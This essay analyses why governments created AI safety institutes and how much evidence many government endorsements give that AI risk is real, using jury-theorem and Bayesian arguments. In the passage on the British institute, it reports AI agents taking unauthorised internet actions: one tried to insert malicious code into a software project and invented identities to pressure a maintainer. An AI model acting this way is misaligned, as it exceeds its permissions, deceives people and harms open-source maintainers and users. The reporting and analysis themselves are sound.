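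The dates also suggest copying, at least in Japan's case. Japan founded its institute three months after Britain and the United States announced theirs, before anyone could know whether such institutes worked. The American case is less clear because Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the same summit.

### Learning

For the same reason, the first wave can't have learned from the results of earlier institutes. There is better evidence of learning afterwards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes now use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations, and that other countries often had British help in setting up their institutes.

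This shows that governments learned from Britain how to test models, but not that British results convinced them the risk was serious. Shared software also makes the tests a little less independent, since a flaw in Inspect could mislead several institutes at once.

Germany had more information when it decided on an institute in 2026. Wählisch writes that the subject gained attention there during a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the financial system. Two years earlier, Germany had joined the agreement to create the international network without founding an institute. A common shock therefore explains the timing better than imitation does, although the British institute was an obvious model by then.

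### Competition

According to CFG, more countries founded institutes because each wanted to shape AI governance in its own way. Its brief relies mainly on published documents and also on interviews with institute staff and researchers, and it doesn't show how any particular government decided. Some AI companies told CFG they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it came first. CFG calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that founding an institute early was not enough to get a government access to models.

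The British institute lost access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models in September 2026 after the White House asked the companies to hold them back so that American agencies could review them first. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration withdrew the request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days.

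The episode shows that governments value early access and that the developers' home government has an advantage in getting it. It is weaker evidence about why governments founded institutes in 2023 and 2024. India and Kenya, for example, could hardly have expected to test American models before Britain did.

### Pressure to join the network

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to create a network of institutes, and launched it in San Francisco that November. The first-wave institutes existed by then, so the network can't explain why they were founded. It could explain some of the later ones, since a country without an institute might have feared being left out.

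A country didn't need a dedicated institute to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding statement (2024) also covers "government mandated offices". Kenya became the only African member. Wählisch counts Kenya among the countries with an institute, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) omits Kenya from its list and proposes an institute for the whole continent. India founded an institute without becoming a member, and Germany and Italy signed the Seoul agreement without founding one at the time.

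There is no sign that anyone threatened countries that stayed out, so this wasn't coercion in Simmons and colleagues' sense. The network probably encouraged governments to name a representative, as the EU did, more than it encouraged them to build a new testing centre.

### Does the capacity match the name?

The British institute comes closest to having the staff, access and freedom to publish that an independent assessment needs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, says no other independent body has gained the same access to models before release. The institute also publishes results that embarrass it. According to Wählisch, it disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it.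 The institute's staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not been actively monitoring them.

But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Wählisch points out that an institute in this position might soften its criticism of a company to protect its access. The AI Security Institute has agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which make access more regular but leave it voluntary.

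The American centre is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimated it needed at least $84 million to do everything the administration had asked of it. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent head.

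The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. Some of its work is still public. NIST, the agency that houses the centre, lists draft guidance from it that is open for comment until February 2027. In July the AI Security Institute published a joint assessment with the American centre of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model was behind the leading American models in cyber abilities. So the centre still has people who can test models, though it shares less of what they find.

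### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association opened at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025, and its founders presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents to find out where it came from. As of June 2025, the association did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, and it was not set up to test models.

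The association brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Some members test models, though the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear. One member, a centre for industrial development, has little connection to AI. It may be there to provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

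A small group of well-connected experts built the association over several years.

- *Andrew Yao*, a Tsinghua computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".
- *Xue Lan*, who leads a Tsinghua institute on AI governance, is an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.
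- *Fu Ying*, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article.
- *Zeng Yi*, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the extinction statement of May 2023.

The new British and American institutes gave these experts a model. In June 2024, at a conference in Beijing, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after comments by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. In July the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it should cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and a coalition meant that the government did not have to choose between them.

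Singer and colleagues think that the experts were genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government supported them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. The association's design fits this view. Its website seems to be only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts "development" first. A document from the launch says that foreign institutes work on evaluation, research and standards, which are largely the functions Britain had given its own institute. This looks like emulation combined with competition for influence, although the experts who pushed for the association had their own reasons.

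It is hard to tell how far the association speaks for the Chinese state. Fu wrote that it had government support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which part of the government gave it. In April 2025, two months after the launch, the party's Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for risk warning and emergency response systems. Singer and colleagues suggest that the association may be influencing China's leaders. But the party had made AI safety a goal before the association existed, so the leaders may have been following their own earlier policy. The association's launch document, which called for early warnings about AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", is good evidence of what the experts believed but much weaker evidence of what the government did.

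The association's history also makes China's agreement with Western governments look less independent. Chinese officials may have had little contact with Western AI companies and donors, but their advisers knew the same scientists. Yao and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article on extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio, its first author, and Zeng was on the advisory panel for Bengio's international report. Some Chinese scientists had held the concern since the late 2010s, so it wasn't simply imported. Still, an official in Beijing who relied on these advisers in 2024 would have heard partly from the same circle as ministers in London.

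### When the leaders changed course

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change narrowed the mandate to national security and dropped civil society's concerns. But the institute kept studying whether people could lose control of AI, the subject of its directors' letter in November 2026. The new name therefore doesn't show that Britain had become less worried about catastrophe.

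The American change went further. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute would keep "safety" in its name and, according to a draft press release, most of its duties. In June the government instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the statement doesn't mention loss of control. He also told the centre to examine foreign models and protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad.

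In 2026 the centre got a third name, which appears in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The whole federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The new name is therefore not necessarily a sign that the government now expected machines far more intelligent than people. The centre's six duties are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

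Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June. The bill would write the centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Meanwhile, according to the Associated Press, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would politicise the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more money and attention.

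The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* listed the same ten members as at the launch and said that Britain would now coordinate their work. The United States had been the first chair. The network now concentrates on how to test AI reliably, and issued guidance after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says that the United States withdrew from joint testing and that the network's coordinating role was increasingly nominal. However, Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 together, so at least some joint testing continued.

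If other governments had been imitating the leaders, they would be expected to have changed their own institutes' names and priorities too. Canada kept its institute's name, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), from October, still calls it the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The two countries agreed to share information about frontier AI and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Germany did choose Britain's new term, "AI Security Institute", for its own institute's English name, but the difference hardly exists in German, because *Sicherheit* means both safety and security.

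The American change is a better test of imitation than the British one, because Britain renamed its institute but kept funding it and using its results. A year after the United States turned towards innovation, Germany decided to found an institute to study the risks of advanced models, but had not settled which authority would have to act if the institute found a serious danger.

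## How much evidence do many endorsing governments give that the risk is real?

At least 40 countries have endorsed one of the main texts on AI risk, and ten jurisdictions had an AI safety institute by February 2025. A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 supports the inference that so many governments are unlikely to be wrong together, but only under conditions that governments mostly don't meet.

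### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies when a group answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates that the majority of 10,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time will be right 98% of the time. The majority of 25 governments that were each right 60% of the time would be right about 85% of the time.

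The governments at Bletchley, however, were deciding whether to join a text that mentioned the "potential" for catastrophic harm alongside statements about fairness, innovation and cooperation, not voting on a yes-or-no fact. A government could have good reasons to sign that have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, such as its relations with Britain. It is also hard to know whether governments are right more than half the time about dangers from technology that doesn't exist yet. If they are usually wrong, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

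Governments also fail the independence condition, and they can fail it without ever talking to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine a trial in which sunny weather makes every juror a little more inclined to see the good in the defendant. The jurors' verdicts are then correlated even if they never meet. Shared evidence has the same effect. If every government reads the same few misleading studies, most will make the same mistake.

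Dietrich and Spiekermann have also proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. Larger groups are still more likely to be right, but only up to a limit, which is roughly the chance that the shared evidence points the right way. So if there is a 70% chance that the published evidence on AI risk points the right way, a majority of governments relying on it can't be right more than about 70% of the time, however many there are.

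### How many judgments are 28 signatures?

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a crowd. Suppose n governments each estimate the size of a risk, their errors are typically equally large, and the average correlation between the errors of any two governments is r. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

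n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of governments equals the actual number if r is 0 and falls to one if r is 1. The table gives the effective number for the 28 countries at Bletchley, the roughly 40 that have endorsed at least one main text, and a group the size of the 87 that signed in New Delhi.

| Governments | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1 |
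| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 87 | 87 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation between governments' judgments removes most of the evidence that many endorsements would otherwise provide. If the correlation is r, the effective number of independent judgments can't exceed 1/r, however many governments join. That limit is 10 when r is 0.1 and 2 when r is 0.5. Adding 59 countries to the original 28 is therefore worth at most one or two more independent judgments if r is 0.1, and almost nothing if r is 0.5.

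Nobody has measured r for governments' beliefs about AI, and measuring it would be difficult because a signature doesn't reveal a government's estimate of the risk. Two facts suggest that r is well above zero: the G7 and the EU took lists of dangers from the White House, and 21 countries signed declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi that differed greatly in what they said about risk.

A shared judgment can be sound even when the effective number is low. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that independence alone doesn't make a group reliable. Ten identical experts who work separately are more or less checking the same evidence ten times. Wright argues that independence helps by exposing a claim to more critical viewpoints. Discussion makes two experts' views more dependent, but it may also make them more likely to be right, because the experts may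 rule out alternatives together that neither could have ruled out alone. An international report by many specialists may work like this.

### What a signature adds

Another way to measure the evidence is to divide the probability that a government would act as it did if the risk is serious by the probability that it would do so if the risk is not serious. An observer should then multiply the odds that the risk is serious by the result.

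Suppose a state signs a declaration with probability 0.95 if the risk is serious and 0.90 if it is not. These figures, like the others in this section about how governments behave, are invented. One signature then multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Suppose also that a government studying the risk would publish a report calling it serious with probability 0.6 if it is serious and 0.2 if it is not. Such a report multiplies the odds by 3. The last column of the table is for an observer who initially thinks the risk has a 10% chance of being serious.

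| What the observer learns | Odds multiplied by | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One state signs | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| 28 states sign independently | 4.5 | 34% |
| The host signs and 27 states follow it automatically | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| One state refuses to sign | 0.5 | 5% |
| One government studies the risk and calls it serious | 3 | 25% |
| One government studies the risk and doesn't call it serious | 0.5 | 5% |

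It would take about 20 independent signatures to equal one such study, because a state would probably sign even if the risk weren't serious. A refusal is twice as likely if the risk isn't serious (0.10 against 0.05), so one refusal cancels out about 13 independent signatures, provided the state refused because of its view of the risk. The British and American refusals in Paris don't meet that condition, because the text didn't mention catastrophe.

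The unanimity at Bletchley is a reason to doubt that the signatures were independent. With these probabilities, 28 states deciding separately would all sign 24% of the time if the risk were serious, and 5% of the time if it weren't. Unanimity is much more likely if most states followed the host, or if Britain invited countries it expected to agree.

### Can a follower add anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether people who take their opinion from someone else add any evidence of their own. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and argues that counting the followers is pointless. Let H be the claim in question, X the leader's belief in it and Y the follower's. Learning that both of them believe H multiplies the odds of H by

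[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

The first fraction is the leader's contribution and the second is the follower's. A blind follower always agrees with the leader, whether or not H is true, so the second fraction is 1 and the follower's endorsement adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 for a follower who agrees 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

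A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. According to Goldman, this can happen if the follower investigated separately, or examined the leader's reasons and looked for objections. For example, a government might review the host's evidence, accept every sound claim and reject half of the false ones. This government is twice as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, so its agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true.

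A small group of independent judges can therefore provide stronger evidence than a large group of followers. Goldman would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. Similarly, endorsements from two governments that have tested AI models may be stronger evidence than endorsements from twenty that haven't.

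Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate the reply with a weather forecaster. If several sensible people repeat the forecaster's prediction because they know the forecaster's record, their trust is some evidence that the forecaster is good. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at predicting the weather. In a later book, Coady applied this idea to climate change, arguing that even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for their view of it, they are well placed to know which colleagues to believe.

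Barnett's test in *Belief Dependence* seems to settle most of this dispute. An opinion adds nothing if someone who already knew the other opinions could have predicted it with certainty. In Barnett's example, a student named Chad considers whether Beth is reliable and then copies her answer in a logic exam. If we didn't know what Chad would conclude about Beth, we learn from his matching answer that he judged her reliable, which is a reason to trust her more. If we already knew that he trusted her, we learn nothing new. On this view, Coady is right that a careful choice of source is evidence, and Goldman is right that repeating the source afterwards isn't.

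A government that relied on advisers could still add evidence if it was good at choosing them, but it isn't clear that many governments were. In June 2023, the British technology department had few people who could tell a good AI expert from a persuasive one. A country that accepted whichever experts the host put forward didn't choose its advisers, so its endorsement added no evidence in this way.

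Governments also had little reason to be careful. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, accepts his argument about experts but rejects a related one, that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads because people tend not to repeat things they find implausible. Alexandra replies that this works in places like offices, where a false rumour can hurt the people who believe it, some of them know the relevant facts, and everyone knows who is unreliable, but that in a group with shared prejudices a false rumour can seem plausible to everyone. Signing a non-binding declaration resembles the office case only weakly, because a government loses little if the declaration turns out to be wrong.

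Estlund finds that voters can follow an opinion leader and still be independent, so the jury theorem still applies to them. In one example, the leader is right 80% of the time. Two voters each agree with the leader in 60% of cases, which is more than chance, and each is right 60% of the time. Both are right together in 36% of cases, as independence requires (0.6 × 0.6). Following the leader makes them more accurate than in the comparison case, where they don't follow the leader and are right only 55% of the time.

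But this works only if the voters "add some wisdom" by choosing well when to disagree. Estlund describes a reader who votes as a newspaper recommends seven times out of ten, but is no better than chance at picking the three times to ignore it. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time, this reader is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The correlation between two such readers is about 0.14, so by the formula above 28 of them are worth about six independent ones. The majority in a very large crowd of them would be right about as often as the newspaper, 70% of the time. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) adds the paradox that the jury theorem can fail precisely when the leader is reliable, so a good leader may be bad for the group.

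Estlund's condition suggests that endorsements are better evidence when they come from governments that sometimes reject what the leader proposes. By that standard, the experts who reorganised the White House's list of dangers for the EU's 2025 code add more evidence than the G7 governments, which removed nothing from the list.

### Two mistakes about where a belief came from

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of treating a claim as false because of where it came from. An example is arguing that AI can't be dangerous because AI companies or their donors spread the idea that it is. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A company's favourable report is therefore weak evidence that a drug is good, but it isn't evidence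 that the drug is bad.

A company's warning would count against the risk only if the company was more likely to give it when the risk wasn't serious. This could happen if firms with unimpressive products talked about danger to make those products seem powerful, and firms with dangerous products kept quiet to avoid regulation. But a critic has to show that companies behave this way, because having something to gain doesn't prove that they do. In the example of the self-interested adviser, the official's estimate still rose slightly after the warning.

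People may commit the genetic fallacy because discovering a shared source can lower an estimate a lot. Someone who assumed the 28 signatures in the table were independent would have gone from 10% to 34%. On learning that 27 of the states had automatically followed the host, this person should drop to 10.5%. This drop only corrects the earlier mistake and is no reason to go below 10%.

Agreement can still be evidence when it has a shared source. If 28 governments all rely on one good study, their agreement is as strong as the study, which in the example above would multiply the odds by 3. An endorsement that only repeats earlier warnings adds nothing for someone who has read them, but it can inform people who haven't.

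When many endorsements rest on a few sources, the main task left is to judge how reliable those sources are. Goldman thinks a source's track record may be the best guide. People who can't predict an eclipse can still see on the day whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Nobody can check a prediction of catastrophe this way in time for the result to be useful, but people can check predictions about the steps that might lead to one. For example, the Government Office for Science deserves a little credit for listing AI systems' ability to recognise a test before testers found signs of it, though it listed this only as a possibility.

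Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, for instance if its researchers exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to win funding. Asking more experts from the same field wouldn't reveal the bias.

### Governments that play the risk down

Some officials, such as JD Vance and Howard Lutnick in the United States, have suggested that the danger is exaggerated. Their statements need the same scrutiny, because the US government wants American companies to lead in AI and its officials might well have said this whether or not the risk was serious.

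Suppose a government in this position plays the risk down with probability 0.9 if the risk isn't serious and 0.8 if it is. A statement playing down the risk should then lead an observer to multiply the odds of a serious risk by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which lowers a 10% probability to about 9%. Ten such statements would lower it to about 3% if the governments had decided independently. If nine had simply copied the first, it should stay at about 9%.

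Governments can adopt other people's reassurance about AI risk as easily as their alarm. A minister who repeats, without checking, the companies' argument that regulation would lose the race with China is relying on someone else's judgment, just like one who repeats the extinction statement. A smaller country may also play down the risk because Washington does.

A sceptical government would add much more evidence by doing its own independent assessment. None of the government assessments described earlier concluded that the danger was negligible, but this may not mean much, because officials who find nothing alarming have less reason to publish. Suppose an alarming finding triples the odds that the risk is real and a reassuring one halves them. If three governments study the risk and only one finds it serious, the three results together multiply the odds by 0.75, and an observer who started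 at 10% should end at about 8%. If the other two never publish, the observer sees only the alarming report and ends at 25%.
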